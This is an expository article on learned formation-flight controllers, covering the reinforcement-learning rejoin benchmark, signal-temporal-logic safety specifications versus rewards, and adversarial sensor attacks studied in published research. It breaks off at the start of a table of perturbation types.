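# Learned formation-flight controllers: adversarial perturbations, falsification of safety specifications, and certification

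## How a neural network learns to fly in formation

In formation flight, two or more aircraft fly close together. One leads, and the others, called wingmen, each hold an assigned position beside or behind it. In a manoeuvre called the rejoin, a wingman starts some way off, flies to an assigned region near the lead, and stays there without colliding. Human pilots learn this by practice, and in recent years researchers have trained neural networks to do it too, mostly in simulation.

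A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Here it takes in the wingman's sensor readings of the lead aircraft and outputs throttle and rudder commands. A network trained by reinforcement learning can fly the rejoin well on average and still hit the lead if an attacker or a chance error shifts its sensor readings slightly in the wrong direction. Engineers can search for a single flight that goes wrong (falsification), compute how large a sensing error must be before a collision becomes possible, or try to prove that no collision can happen within stated limits (verification). The authorities that certify aircraft then have to judge how strong this evidence is. Much of what can go wrong stems from the training method.

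### Learning from a score

In reinforcement learning, the network learns by trial and error, without being shown how a good wingman flies. As Milosevic explains in *Artificial Potential Fields for Safe Reinforcement Learning in Flight Control Systems* (2020), an agent acts in an environment, receives rewards, and tries to maximize their total. In the rejoin task, the agent is the wingman's controller, and the environment is everything else in the simulator, including the wingman's own airframe and the lead's flight path.

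The *state* is the position, orientation and speed of both aircraft at one instant. The *observation* is the list of numbers the controller receives. A simulator can provide the true state, but a real wingman has only what its sensors measure and what the lead transmits, and those can be wrong. The *action* is the command for the next moment, such as more throttle and a little left rudder. After each action, the simulator computes a *reward*, a single number, from a formula the designer wrote. The *policy* is the rule that turns observations into actions, which here is the neural network. An *episode* is one simulated flight from start to finish, and the *return* is the sum of its rewards.

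In symbols, with $r_t$ for the reward at step $t$, $T$ for the number of steps and $\theta$ for the network's weights:

$$G=\sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t, \qquad J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}[G]$$

$G$ is the return of one flight, and $J$ is the average return over many flights from different starting positions. Training adjusts $\theta$ to increase $J$. Many algorithms also discount later rewards slightly, which changes nothing important here. The formula for $J$ has no separate term for the worst flight.

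Training starts from random weights, and the first flights are hopeless. The wingman wanders off, or flies straight through the lead. But the simulator records every observation, action and reward, and the training algorithm works from that record. For each action it estimates whether the rest of the flight went better or worse than flights usually go from a similar position. The difference is the action's advantage, $A_t$. The algorithm then shifts the weights so that actions with a positive advantage become more probable and the others less so, runs a new batch of flights, and repeats. For a large family of methods the direction of each shift is

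$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t A_t\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid o_t)\Big]$$

where $\pi_\theta(a_t \mid o_t)$ is the probability that the policy gives to action $a_t$ after observation $o_t$. During training the policy therefore works with probabilities, and the randomness is useful, because it makes the wingman try commands that the current weights do not favour. After training, engineers often drop the randomness and always take the most probable action.

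The hard part of training is assigning credit for a result to the actions that caused it. A collision may follow from a turn that the wingman made many seconds earlier, when nothing looked wrong, and the advantage estimate has to trace the collision back to that turn. Learning this takes a great many flights, and a good share of them end badly, so the network cannot learn from scratch in a real aircraft. As Milosevic notes, exploring the unknown is inherently unsafe. Training in simulation avoids this danger, but the network can learn the wrong behaviour wherever the simulated aircraft differs from the real one.

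A trained controller runs in a *closed loop*. Its command moves the aircraft, the movement changes the next observation, and that observation leads to the next command. Krish, Mata and colleagues (2024), in *Provable observation noise robustness for neural network control systems*, write one turn of the loop as

$$x_{i+1} = h\big(x_i,\; g(f(x_i))\big)$$

Here $x_i$ is the state at step $i$, $f$ is the network, $g$ picks an action from the network's outputs, and $h$ is the environment, which advances both aircraft by one time step. If the sensors are off by $\delta_i$, the network receives $x_i+\delta_i$, but $h$ advances the aircraft from the true state $x_i$.

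A wrong command from the controller changes the wingman's position, and the rest of the flight continues from there, whereas an image classifier's wrong label on one picture has no effect on the next picture. If the next observation is accurate, the controller can detect the drift and steer back, so a single bad command may do no harm. A run of errors that all push the wingman in the same direction is more likely to cause harm. Testing the network on one observation at a time therefore gives only limited information about the flight.

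### The Dubins rejoin benchmark

Most research on the safety of learned rejoin controllers needs a shared version of the task, usually one from the US Air Force Research Laboratory. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning Benchmark Environments for Aerospace Control Systems*, Ravaioli, Cunningham and colleagues (2022) observed that reinforcement learning had standard training environments for tasks such as Atari games but none for aerospace, and that many existing environments had no safety constraints. They built a set of simple air and space tasks to fill the gap. Their code library, *SafeRL*, contains the aircraft rejoin in two and three dimensions and a task in which one spacecraft docks with another.

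The planar rejoin is the one that matters here. Its aircraft are of the "Dubins" type, after the mathematician Lester Dubins, who studied the shortest paths for a vehicle that can only move forward and can only turn so sharply. A model of this kind treats the aircraft as a point with a heading. The position equations below appear in this form in *PILOT* (2026), a paper on motion planning for uncrewed aircraft. Two more lines complete the model by letting the controller change the heading and the speed:

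$$\dot p_n = V\cos\psi, \qquad \dot p_e = V\sin\psi$$
$$\dot\psi = \omega, \qquad \dot V = a$$

The aircraft is at $p_n$ north and $p_e$ east, with speed $V$ and heading $\psi$, and a dot means rate of change. The controller can command only the turn rate $\omega$ and the acceleration $a$. This matches SafeRL's description of its planar task as having throttle and heading control. Papers that use the benchmark loosely call the turn command "rudder", though a real aeroplane turns mainly by banking. The library's three-dimensional version adds flight angle and roll.

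The equations leave out much of real flight. They hold altitude constant, assuming that a separate system controls it. *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* (2024) derives a related three-dimensional model from the full equations of motion, mainly by assuming that the angle of attack (between the wing and the oncoming air) and the sideslip (the sideways angle between the nose and the direction of travel) are negligible. A wing stalls when its angle of attack gets too large, so an aircraft in this model cannot stall. The equations also omit the turbulent wake behind the lead, which a real wingman has to avoid. These simplifications are reasonable for a benchmark, and Ravaioli and colleagues call their scenarios simple. But whether aircraft collide in this simulator is only indirect evidence about real aircraft.

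The network is small by current standards. *PREMAP* (2024), a paper on analysing neural networks mathematically, describes one for this task with eight inputs, two hidden layers of 256 neurons each, and eight outputs. If every neuron connects to every neuron in the next layer, it has about 70,000 weights. The first four outputs score four rudder settings, and the last four score four throttle settings. The controller applies the highest-scoring setting from each group, so at every step it issues one of sixteen possible commands.

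The original task has continuous controls, so the rudder and throttle can take any value in a range. Krish and colleagues trained a version with the same four-by-four layout because their method works through the possible commands one by one and so needs a finite list. A result about the sixteen-command controller may not hold for the continuous one.

Accounts of the eight inputs differ. In PREMAP they are the position, heading and velocity of each aircraft. Krish and colleagues describe them as relative observations among the lead, the wingman and the rejoin region. They trained their own network with the benchmark's code, so their description probably deserves more weight. Relative inputs also make more engineering sense. If the lead is 800 feet ahead and slightly to the right, the correct command is the same wherever the aircraft are, and a network with relative inputs does not have to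 learn it separately for each location.

The target is a *rejoin region*, which SafeRL defines relative to the lead's position and orientation. The wingman has to enter the region and remain inside it. A closely related definition appears in *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control* (2022), a safety analysis of a neural network controller that flies the rejoin. There the flight lead assigns a distance $\varrho$ and an aspect angle $\theta_{AA}$, which is zero directly behind the lead and 90 degrees directly to its side. In the plane, with $p_L$ and $\psi_L$ for the lead's position and heading, the assigned point on one side is

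$$p_R = p_L + \varrho\,\big(\cos(\psi_L+\pi+\theta_{AA}),\ \sin(\psi_L+\pi+\theta_{AA})\big)$$

and the rejoin succeeds when the wingman, at $p_W$, has stayed within a tolerance $\varrho_e$ of that point for long enough:

$$\lVert p_W-p_R\rVert \le \varrho_e \quad\text{and}\quad t_{\text{rejoin}} \ge t_{\text{success}}$$

Both halves count. A wingman that shoots through the right spot at high speed has not rejoined.

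Krish and colleagues started their test flights 500 feet from the lead, already inside the rejoin region, and counted any approach to within 150 feet as a collision. In their general form, an episode ends after a maximum number of time steps or when the state enters a specified set. In a rejoin, a collision belongs in that set, and a designer may add a completed rejoin or a wingman so far away that the rest of the flight would teach the network nothing.

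That leaves the reward. In SafeRL it sits in a configuration file, separate from the simulator, and a researcher can change it without touching the rest. The freedom has a cost: Ravaioli and colleagues warn that small differences in rewards can drastically change how hard an environment is and what comes out of it. An invented example shows how. Let $d_t$ be the distance from the wingman to the rejoin region, and suppose that each step lasts one second and earns

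$$r_t = 0.01\,(d_{t-1}-d_t) \;+\; 1\cdot[\text{inside the region}] \;-\; 100\cdot[\text{collision}]$$

where each bracket equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. The first term pays for progress. Summed over a flight, its intermediate distances cancel and only the first and last remain, so a wingman that circles back and forth gains nothing by it. The second term pays for staying in place.

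A wingman that closes 3,000 feet and then holds position for 60 seconds has a return of 30 + 60 = 90. One that closes the same distance, holds for 40 seconds and then hits the lead aircraft gets 30 + 40 − 100 = −30. If the collision penalty were 10 instead of 100, the second flight would score 30 + 40 − 10 = 60, more than a safe flight that took longer to arrive and held position for only 20 seconds (30 + 20 = 50). Training would then favour the crash over that safe flight, even though the task, the aircraft and the network were unchanged. Designers usually choose such coefficients by trying many combinations, which doesn't guarantee that the one they choose ranks every safe flight above every unsafe one.

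### Why formation flight is a hard case

Flying straight and level is easy for a controller, and autopilots have done it for over a century. Formation flight is harder, first because there is so little room. At the distances Krish and colleagues used, a wingman in its proper place is 350 feet from a collision. If it overtakes the lead by 50 feet per second, it covers that gap in seven seconds. It cannot stop, and it has no room to turn around. In the Dubins model, the radius of a turn is $V/\omega$, so at 300 feet per second and a gentle turn of 3 degrees per second, the radius is about 5,700 feet, more than a mile.

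The target also moves in ways that the wingman does not control. Suppose the lead begins that same gentle turn while the wingman is 500 feet off to its side. The rejoin region swings round with the lead, so to stay in place the wingman has to fly about 26 feet per second faster than the lead on the outside of the turn, or about 26 feet per second slower on the inside. The wingman's observations may give no warning before the turn starts. Training can hide this difficulty if the lead is always predictable, because the network gets no practice following any other kind. In *Learning Environment for the Air Domain (LEAD)* (2023), a network learned two-ship formation in simulation from inputs that included the bearing and distance to its assigned point, while the lead's behaviour was simple and predetermined.

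The wingman also needs an accurate estimate of its position relative to the lead. An aircraft flying alone can tolerate a 100-foot error in its own position, but for the wingman the same error is more than a quarter of its safety margin. If the wingman's estimate of the lead's heading is off by 10 degrees, the computed rejoin point 500 feet away shifts by about 87 feet, even when both positions are exactly right. If the lead transmits its position by radio and the message is half a second old, then at 300 feet per second the lead appears 150 feet behind where it really is, a distance equal to the collision radius. An engineer can correct for a known delay, but an unknown or changing one is harder to correct, and in a closed loop its effects can build up from step to step.

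### Out of the simulator

Controllers built with machine learning have already flown real fighter aircraft near other aircraft. The best-known flights were part of the Air Combat Evolution programme of the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) and used the X-62A, a modified F-16 that the US Air Force Test Pilot School flies as a research aircraft. *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* (Kohler, 2024) reports 21 test flights, including the first in-air dogfights between an AI-controlled aircraft and crewed F-16s, in 2023. In the nose-to-nose engagements, the two aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour. Aircraft closing at that speed cover 2,000 feet in just over a second. Safety pilots on board could switch off the AI, but according to Kohler they never had to during the dogfights.

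Kohler writes about machine learning in general and does not mention reinforcement learning. The Air Force Research Laboratory is a little more specific about the agents its team flies on the X-62. The agents train in simulation on high-performance computers, and the team then uses flights to check how far the real aircraft departs from the simulated one. The team can update an agent from flight data and have it back in the air within hours. Engineers credit the aircraft's safety trip system for that speed, which suggests that much of the confidence in these flights comes from the equipment around the network.

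Earlier X-62 tests largely simulated the sensor inputs, according to DefenseScoop's *Air Force expands autonomous flight tests with live, AI-enabled intercepts* (2026). HAVE HEAT, a test programme of April 2026, used live data instead. The X-62 carried an infrared search-and-track pod, which detects other aircraft by their heat rather than by radar, and an AI agent used the pod's readings to steer towards a crewed T-38 jet. DefenseScoop reports 27 intercepts over eight flights, a count that Air & Space Forces Magazine's *AI-Driven X-62 Intercepts Crewed Jets in Test* attributes to Lockheed Martin, the pod's maker. The Air Force's own account, Kohler's *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades*, confirms the intercepts but does not give their number or explain how the agent learned. The live sensor matters for the rejoin problem because it is the first link in the loop where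 an error can enter. None of these announcements gives figures for sensor error or for how closely the aircraft held its intended path.

Van Hamersveld, Smeur and Kriachko (2026) ran a smaller project and disclosed more of their method. In *Autonomous fixed-wing interception using reinforcement learning*, they trained a network to fly a fixed-wing drone into other drones. They used proximal policy optimisation, a popular algorithm of the kind described above that limits how far the policy can change in each round of training. The network takes in filtered observations from a single camera and sends commands directly to the drone's actuators. After training in a custom simulator, it intercepted manoeuvring fixed-wing targets in real outdoor flight, which shows that a policy trained by reinforcement learning can follow another aircraft using only sensor data. Formation flight is a different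 task, though, because a wingman has to get close to the other aircraft without hitting it.

Less has been published on learned formation flight with fixed-wing aircraft. The LEAD experiment and the rejoin flights of Krish and colleagues were both done in simulation. It is unclear whether anyone has yet used a learned controller to fly a wingman in close formation with a real lead aircraft.

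## Safety specifications and how they differ from rewards

An engineer cannot tell from a high average return whether the wingman ever came within 150 feet of the lead. Checking that requires a *safety specification*, a statement precise enough for a computer to determine whether any recorded flight satisfies it. The simplest kind is a set of forbidden states. Krish and colleagues count a flight as safe if it never enters the unsafe set, which for the rejoin contains every state with less than 150 feet between the aircraft. A set of states cannot express timing requirements, such as a deadline or an instruction to stay somewhere for a while. Engineers can express these in *signal temporal logic* (STL), a formal language for requirements on quantities that change over time.

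### Two requirements for the rejoin

An STL formula combines comparisons, such as "the separation is at least 150 feet", using "and", "or", "not" and operators for time. *TGPO* (Meng, Chen and Fan, 2025), a paper on training robots to carry out STL tasks, describes the usual time operators. *Always*, written $\Box_{[a,b]}$, means that a statement is true at every moment from $a$ to $b$ seconds from now. *Eventually*, written $\Diamond_{[a,b]}$, means that it is true at one or more of those moments. *Until* means that one statement stays true until another becomes true, which must happen within the time bounds. For example, "Stay 1,000 feet away until the lead clears you to join" is an *until* requirement.

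Let $s(t)$ be the separation between the aircraft in feet at time $t$, and $e(t)$ the distance from the wingman to its assigned point. For a flight of 60 seconds, two requirements might read

$$\varphi_{\text{sep}} = \Box_{[0,60]}\,\big(s(t)\ge 150\big)$$
$$\varphi_{\text{join}} = \Diamond_{[0,40]}\,\Box_{[0,20]}\,\big(e(t)\le 100\big)$$

The separation formula requires at least 150 feet between the aircraft throughout the flight. The rejoin formula requires that at some moment in the first 40 seconds the wingman is within 100 feet of its assigned point, and that it stays that close for the next 20 seconds. It adds a deadline to the task as *SafeRL* defines it. (Apart from the 150 feet, the numbers are invented.)

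The order of the operators matters. If "always" came first, as in $\Box_{[0,40]}\Diamond_{[0,20]}$, the formula would require only that the wingman is never more than 20 seconds from its next visit to the region, so a wingman that repeatedly left and returned within 20 seconds would pass.

### How close a flight came

A yes-or-no check treats a flight that passed the lead at 151 feet like one that never came closer than 400. STL therefore has a second reading, which gives each flight a signed number, the *specification margin*. The STL literature calls it "robustness". Meng and colleagues give the rules, here with $m$ for the margin and $\mu$ for any quantity that has to be at least zero:

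$$m(\mu\ge 0,\,t)=\mu(t),\qquad m(\neg\varphi,\,t)=-m(\varphi,\,t)$$
$$m(\varphi_1\wedge\varphi_2,\,t)=\min\{m(\varphi_1,t),\;m(\varphi_2,t)\}$$
$$m(\Box_{[a,b]}\varphi,\,t)=\inf_{r\in[a,b]} m(\varphi,\,t+r),\qquad m(\Diamond_{[a,b]}\varphi,\,t)=\sup_{r\in[a,b]} m(\varphi,\,t+r)$$
$$m(\varphi_1\,U_{[a,b]}\,\varphi_2,\,t)=\sup_{t'\in[t+a,\,t+b]}\min\Big\{m(\varphi_2,t'),\ \inf_{t''\in[t,t']}m(\varphi_1,t'')\Big\}$$

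In a recorded flight with a finite number of time steps, "inf" is the smallest value and "sup" the largest. So the margin for "always" is the margin at the worst moment, the margin for "eventually" is the one at the best moment, and the margin for "and" is the lower of the two requirements' margins. A negative margin means the flight violated the specification. Qin, Aréchiga and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Testing for Cyber-Physical Systems using Reinforcement Learning*, note that many variants of this calculation exist. Their method works with any variant that a computer can evaluate efficiently.

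Here is an invented flight in which the wingman overshoots and then settles back.

| Time (s) | Separation $s$ (ft) | $s-150$ | Distance from assigned point $e$ (ft) | $100-e$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3,000 | 2,850 | 2,600 | −2,500 |
| 10 | 1,900 | 1,750 | 1,500 | −1,400 |
| 20 | 900 | 750 | 480 | −380 |
| 30 | 190 | 40 | 340 | −240 |
| 40 | 420 | 270 | 90 | 10 |
| 50 | 480 | 330 | 40 | 60 |
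| 60 | 510 | 360 | 30 | 70 |

The separation margin is the smallest entry in the third column, 40 feet. For the rejoin, each moment up to 40 seconds has a smallest entry in the last column over the 20 seconds that follow, and the rejoin margin is the largest of these minimums. The minimum is 10 feet from 40 seconds, −240 feet from 30 seconds, and lower still from earlier moments, so the rejoin margin is 10 feet. The margin for both requirements together is the smaller of the two margins, also 10 feet.

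If the closest approach had been 140 feet instead of 190, the separation margin would have fallen to −10, and the flight would have been a *counterexample*, a flight that violates the specification. The average separation over the seven rows would have fallen only from 1,057 feet to 1,050.

The rejoin margin is measured in feet, so if the deadline were 30 seconds instead of 40, this flight would have a margin of −240 even though it was only ten seconds late. The separation shrinks by 710 feet between the table's rows at 20 and 30 seconds, so the wingman may have come closer than 190 feet between two rows, and a real checker has to look at every time step. The margin also describes only the path that the aircraft flew. A sensor error would have changed the controller's commands and therefore the path, possibly leading to a collision, so a margin of 40 feet does not mean that the wingman can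 tolerate a 40-foot sensor error.

### A claim about every flight

A return combines different goals into one number. *Optimizing Rewards while meeting ω-regular Constraints* (Zeitler, Miller and colleagues, 2024) uses the example of a fleet of autonomous wingmen. The designer wants them to keep up with the leader, stay clear of it and of each other, and perhaps save fuel, and must combine these goals in a single reward. Good performance on one goal can then offset bad performance on another, as time in position offset a crash in the earlier example with a collision penalty of only 10.

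A margin does not allow this kind of trade, because a minimum depends only on the worst term. If one requirement is in feet and another in feet per second, the engineer has to scale them to make them comparable before taking the minimum. But scaling by a positive factor never changes a sign, so the same flights violate the specification whatever factors the engineer picks, whereas changing the coefficients in a reward can change which flight scores higher.

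Averaging the return over many flights during training is a separate difficulty. In an invented example, a rejoin earns +1000, a collision −1000 and a timeout 0. Over 1,000 flights, controller A rejoins 999 times and collides once. Controller B rejoins 950 times and times out in the other 50.

$$\text{A: } \frac{999\times 1000 - 1000}{1000} = 998 \qquad\qquad \text{B: } \frac{950\times 1000}{1000} = 950$$

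A is the better controller by mean return. But the separation specification must hold on every flight, so A's one collision violates it, however many good flights follow. B has not violated it so far, but this doesn't show that B satisfies it, because B could still violate it on flight 1,001.

Controller B violates the rejoin requirement fifty times, so neither controller satisfies both requirements. Keeping the requirements separate is still useful, because a late wingman can usually go round and try again, and nobody should have to decide how much lateness to accept by trading it off against collisions.

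A yes-or-no check against a specification doesn't rank controllers well. If the specification forbids collisions, a controller that collides once in a thousand flights and one that collides every other flight both fail it. An engineer deciding which of the two to train further would look at the collision rate or the return. Some specifications also set limits on rates, such as "fewer than one collision in a million flights". A single collision does not refute such a specification, because it applies to the whole population of flights.

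### When the formula gives the wrong answer

A wingman that turns away at the start and never comes back has a separation margin of thousands of feet, so judged on separation alone it is the best controller available. But it fails the requirement to rejoin. A requirement to avoid something therefore needs to be paired with a requirement to achieve something.

Training can push controllers towards this kind of safety. *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* (Tetteh and Fleming, 2026) evaluated algorithms that try to limit how often a simulated robot violates safety rules on its way to a goal. On one task, constrained policy optimisation kept its average safety cost at 19, under the limit of 25. Its return was 2.9, compared with about 25 for three other algorithms that were all well over the limit, so it had largely stopped doing the task. It was still unsafe in the worst tenth of its episodes,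 where the safety cost averaged 139.

The opposite error is to blame a controller for a collision that no controller could have prevented. Suppose the wingman starts 200 feet directly behind the lead and is closing at 100 feet per second. It has half a second before it breaks the 150-foot limit. If it can slow by only 10 feet per second each second and turn at 3 degrees per second, it can change almost nothing in that time. Every controller fails from this start, so the failure doesn't help distinguish a good controller from a bad one. *Safe Value Functions* (Massiani, Heim and colleagues, 2021) separates avoidable from unavoidable failures using the *viability kernel*, a concept from control theory. The kernel is the set of states from which at least one controller can avoid failure forever. A flight outside it may look fine for a while, but it will eventually fail.

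The specification also needs to limit the lead's behaviour. Qin and colleagues give the example of a car that has to keep a safe distance from the car in front. If the car in front may reverse down the motorway, no safe controller exists, and finding violations is trivial. They therefore write the limits on the other vehicle in STL too, and count a violation only if that vehicle stayed within them. For the rejoin, the specification would require the separation to always be at least 150 feet if the flight starts in an allowed state and the lead manoeuvres within stated limits.

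The "if" in such a specification can hide real failures. If an engineer excludes every awkward start and every sharp turn by the lead, almost any controller will satisfy the specification. Excluding only the states outside the viability kernel would be fair, but that kernel is often hard to compute. Krish and colleagues used a filter that takes less computation, keeping only starting states from which the controller flew safely when its sensors were accurate. Each of these flights proves that a safe path from that state existed.

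A specification can also omit necessary requirements. Both rejoin formulas cover only the wingman and the lead, so if three more wingmen are added, two of them can hit each other while every margin stays positive. *Searching for Optimal Runtime Assurance via Reachability and Reinforcement Learning* (Miller, Zeitler and colleagues, 2023) simulated four followers in a V behind a leader, and had to make each follower's unsafe set include the space around every other follower and around the obstacles. A formula also cannot include a quantity that the simulator does not compute, such as the turbulence in the lead's wake. Safety engineers try to close such gaps by deriving requirements systematically from hazards. A reward has the same gaps, but a specification is at least short enough for a pilot to read and notice what is missing.

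### Can a better reward replace the specification?

The ranking of controllers A and B by mean return depends on the chosen collision penalty. A ranks higher at the example's penalty of 1,000, but B ranks higher at any penalty above 49,000. At 100,000, for instance, A's mean return drops to 899, below B's 950.

But the penalty needed depends on how rare collisions are. If A collides once in 100,000 flights, the penalty must be about five million. A test of 1,000 flights would most likely contain no collision, and then the penalty would not affect the measured mean.

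The objection does have good theory behind it. Massiani and colleagues proved, for deterministic systems and under mild assumptions, that some finite penalty always exists at which every optimal controller avoids failure wherever failure is avoidable. Any larger penalty works too. Miller and colleagues went further and gave a formula for a sufficient penalty:

$$P=\frac{r_{\max}}{\gamma^{\,n}\,(1-\gamma)}$$

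Here $r_{\max}$ is the largest reward available in one step, $\gamma$ is the discount factor (a number just below 1 that shrinks each later reward a little more), and $n$ is the number of states. In their experiments, they replaced $n$ with the maximum number of time steps. With their values of $\gamma=0.995$ and 400 steps, $P$ is about $1{,}500\,r_{\max}$, which is manageable.

The formula gives a much larger penalty if the system has random transitions, because it then divides $P$ by the probability of the least likely path of length $n$. If each of 400 steps had two equally likely outcomes, that probability would be $0.5^{400}$, and the penalty would have more than 120 digits. This is a worst-case bound, and a far smaller penalty may work in practice. Miller and colleagues note, though, that knowing the penalty in advance helps in choosing a numerical data type for training.

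Both theorems concern optimal policies, but training may not reach one, as Miller and colleagues' experiments show. At each step, their network chose between an untrusted controller and a safer backup; it did not fly the aircraft itself. The scenarios included a follower and a leader with the same Dubins motion as the rejoin benchmark. The researchers evaluated the network after each of 20 rounds of training and kept the best-performing safe version. The selected versions stayed safe in every scenario, even from starting conditions outside the training set, which is evidence in the penalty's favor. In the basic Dubins scenario, however, the network needed layers of 1,024 units instead of the usual 512 to learn a safe policy. The researchers discovered this by checking for violations separately from the reward.

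Massiani and colleagues warn that very large penalties also cause poor exploration and numerical ill-conditioning in training. Their analysis does not cover the errors of approximate solutions, such as neural networks. Wagner, Kanwar and Ong (2025), in *SB-TRPO*, write that when methods trade reward against a penalty, small penalties tend to produce unsafe policies, and large ones tend to produce policies so cautious that they rarely finish the task. However, Massiani and colleagues cite a benchmark in which simple penalty methods beat more elaborate constrained algorithms. Penalties seem to be a reasonable way to train a safe controller, but using them does not show that the resulting controller is safe.

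Even the theory is weaker for "eventually" requirements. Zeitler and colleagues showed that when a policy must be certain to reach a target at some point, there may be no optimal policy. Suppose a wingman must eventually join the formation, but loitering outside the rejoin region saves fuel and earns a little reward each second. Joining one second later would then always earn more reward, so no joining time is optimal. Zeitler and colleagues also proved that an algorithm can efficiently find policies arbitrarily close to the best possible reward. A deadline removes the difficulty because waiting past it is a violation, which is one more reason to put time bounds in the formula.

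The next proposal is to take safety out of the reward and make it a constraint. The designer defines a cost $c_t$ for unsafe steps and a budget $b$, and training solves

$$\max_\theta\; \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t r_t\Big] \quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t c_t\Big]\le b$$

Time in position can no longer directly offset a collision, but the constraint is still on an average. In a simple case from Tetteh and Fleming, a policy with zero cost in 90 episodes and a cost of 100 in the other 10 has a mean cost of 10. It meets a budget of 25, although one episode in ten has a cost four times that budget. *ProSh* (2025) gives a small example in which the best policy within the budget takes the costly action half the time. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a guarantee for every policy its method selects, but states that the guarantee covers expected cost, not each trajectory.

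How much this matters in practice depends on the task. Tetteh and Fleming ran five standard algorithms on three robot navigation tasks, though not every algorithm on every task. The average cost of the worst tenth of episodes was between 4.4 and 18.2 times the budget. Most of these policies also exceeded the ordinary average budget, so constraining only the average does not fully explain the overruns. On the navigation task they studied most closely, Tetteh and Fleming tried four families of stricter constraints, but return collapsed before the worst episodes came within budget. On two simulated running tasks, several methods brought the worst episodes within budget while maintaining return. Tetteh and Fleming suggest that this works when flawless, high-scoring episodes are already common. None of the tasks involved aircraft, and a rejoin in close quarters could resemble either the navigation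 tasks or the running tasks.

Researchers can choose stricter constraints. *Constraint-Aware Decision Support for Tactical Air Mission Planning* (2026) distinguishes limits on expected cost from limits on the probability of a violation, limits that apply in each state, and constraints that must hold with probability one. Wagner and colleagues take the strictest approach and set the limit on expected cost to zero. Since a cost is never negative, an average of zero means that violations have probability zero. For an "always" requirement, the constraint and the specification are then nearly equivalent, which is the best answer to the objection. Wagner and colleagues proved that, in systems with finitely many states, an idealised version of their algorithm reaches the lowest possible cost, which is zero if a zero-cost policy exists. The practical version approximates the idealised one.

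Two gaps still remain. First, engineers can only estimate an average from a finite number of flights, and an estimate of zero does not prove that the true value is zero. Second, "probability zero" refers only to the starting positions and sensor noise that the simulator generates, whereas an attacker picks the worst sensor error within reach. A specification can cover "every sensor error of up to 50 feet", including errors that the simulator would never produce by chance.

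Training on the margin itself avoids adding unlike things within a flight, but it still averages over flights. If a controller has a margin of 40 feet on 999 flights and −100 feet on one, its average is 39.86 feet. It therefore scores higher than a controller that keeps a margin of 20 feet on every flight, even though it violated the specification once.

The margin is also hard to learn from because it arrives only once, at the end, and often depends on a single moment. Meng and colleagues trained a simulated point moving in two dimensions on ten STL tasks. With the margin as the only reward, it succeeded in 11.73% of tests. A further penalty for breaking "always" constraints raised this to 46.85%, a reward for getting closer to the next goal raised it to 84.59%, and their full method reached 88.99%.

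The controller also needed memory, because the current observation does not show whether the wingman has already held position for 15 seconds. Meng and colleagues had added a clock and progress markers to the observations. When they removed both from the version that scored 84.59%, success fell to 11.43%. The reward that finally worked was no longer the margin. Even the best controller failed about one test in nine, and counting those failures required the formula.

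### Damaging the return and damaging a property

The difference also matters to an attacker. An attack that makes controller A's wingman wander off on every flight cuts the mean return from 998 to 0 without causing a collision. An attack that adds one collision per thousand flights lowers the mean by only 2. Ranking attacks by lost return therefore puts the first far above the second, even though only the second adds collisions.

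Gross, Simão and colleagues (2022), in *Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies via Model Checking*, built their method on this distinction. They wrote properties in a relative of STL that deals in probabilities, such as the probability of a collision within 100 steps. Then they used a model checker, a program that works through all reachable states of a system, to compute that probability exactly, with and without an attack on the policy's observations. They call the difference the *property impact*. Their targeted attack measures this impact for each input separately and then tampers with the most damaging one. For comparison, they ran a standard attack that only tries to upset the network's current choice of action. They also computed the worst that any attack of the same size could do through a given input. The results, as changes in probability:

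| Task and property | Input attacked | Worst case | Targeted attack | Standard attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi drives on without ever delivering its passenger | "done" flag | 0.44 | 0.19 | 0.00 |
| Taxi runs out of fuel with a passenger aboard | fuel reading | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.00 |
| Taxi runs out of fuel with a passenger aboard | y position | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Agent hits an obstacle within 100 steps | obstacle's x position | 0.86 | 0.46 | 0.87 |
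| Power grid blacks out within 100 steps | non-renewable output | 0.95 | 0.39 | 0.98 |
| Stock trader goes bankrupt | selling price | 0.81 | 0.08 | 0.00 |

The standard attack slightly exceeded the single-input worst case in two rows because it could alter the whole observation. It did more damage than the targeted attack in those rows, one of which is the collision task, the closest to formation flight. Gross and colleagues found that targeting helps when the policy still has to do something right before the failure can happen, as when a taxi must pick up a passenger before it can strand them.

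A rejoin has some of that structure. The wingman has to fly most of the way to the lead before the two can collide, so an attack that only scrambles its commands from the start may send it away from the lead instead. Scrambling is more dangerous when the wingman starts inside the rejoin region.

The distinction between rewards and safety specifications nearly disappears when the return simply counts the steps until failure. In a road-crossing game that rewarded only crossing, Gross and colleagues found that reward impact and property impact pointed to much the same inputs. A later comparison by Krish and colleagues on the cart-pole task fits this pattern. In that task, a controller balances a pole on a moving cart and scores for every step that the pole stays up. An existing attack, which trains a second network to minimise the controller's reward, first succeeded with sensor errors of 1.65%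 of the sensor range. The smallest error that could cause a failure from the same starting states was 1.6%, so minimising reward was almost as effective as searching for the violation.

Gross and colleagues also tried to make the taxi agent more robust by training it for 5,000 more episodes under the attack on its "done" flag. The impact of attacks on that input fell from 0.19 to 0, but the impact of attacks on every other input rose to 1.

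These environments were small, with integer states, and the attacks were large relative to them. For example, the taxi's tank holds ten units of fuel, and the attack could shift the reading by two. A model checker that checks states one by one cannot do so for an aircraft whose position and speed vary continuously, at least without first dividing those values into a finite grid.

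## What an adversary can change, and how attacks are found

Gross and colleagues tampered only with what their agents observed, but changes to other parts of the closed loop can also make a wingman's flight go wrong. An *adversarial perturbation* is a change to any part of the loop, within a stated limit, that a person or a program chooses in order to cause a failure. Without this limit, failures would be trivial to find, just as they would be if a specification did not limit the lead's behaviour.

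### Where a perturbation enters the loop

The command at step $i$ is $u_i = g(f(x_i))$, and the aircraft move according to $x_{i+1}=h(x_i,u_i)$. Perturbations can enter this loop in five places.

| What changes | Form | Usual limit | In formation flight |
|---|---|---|---|
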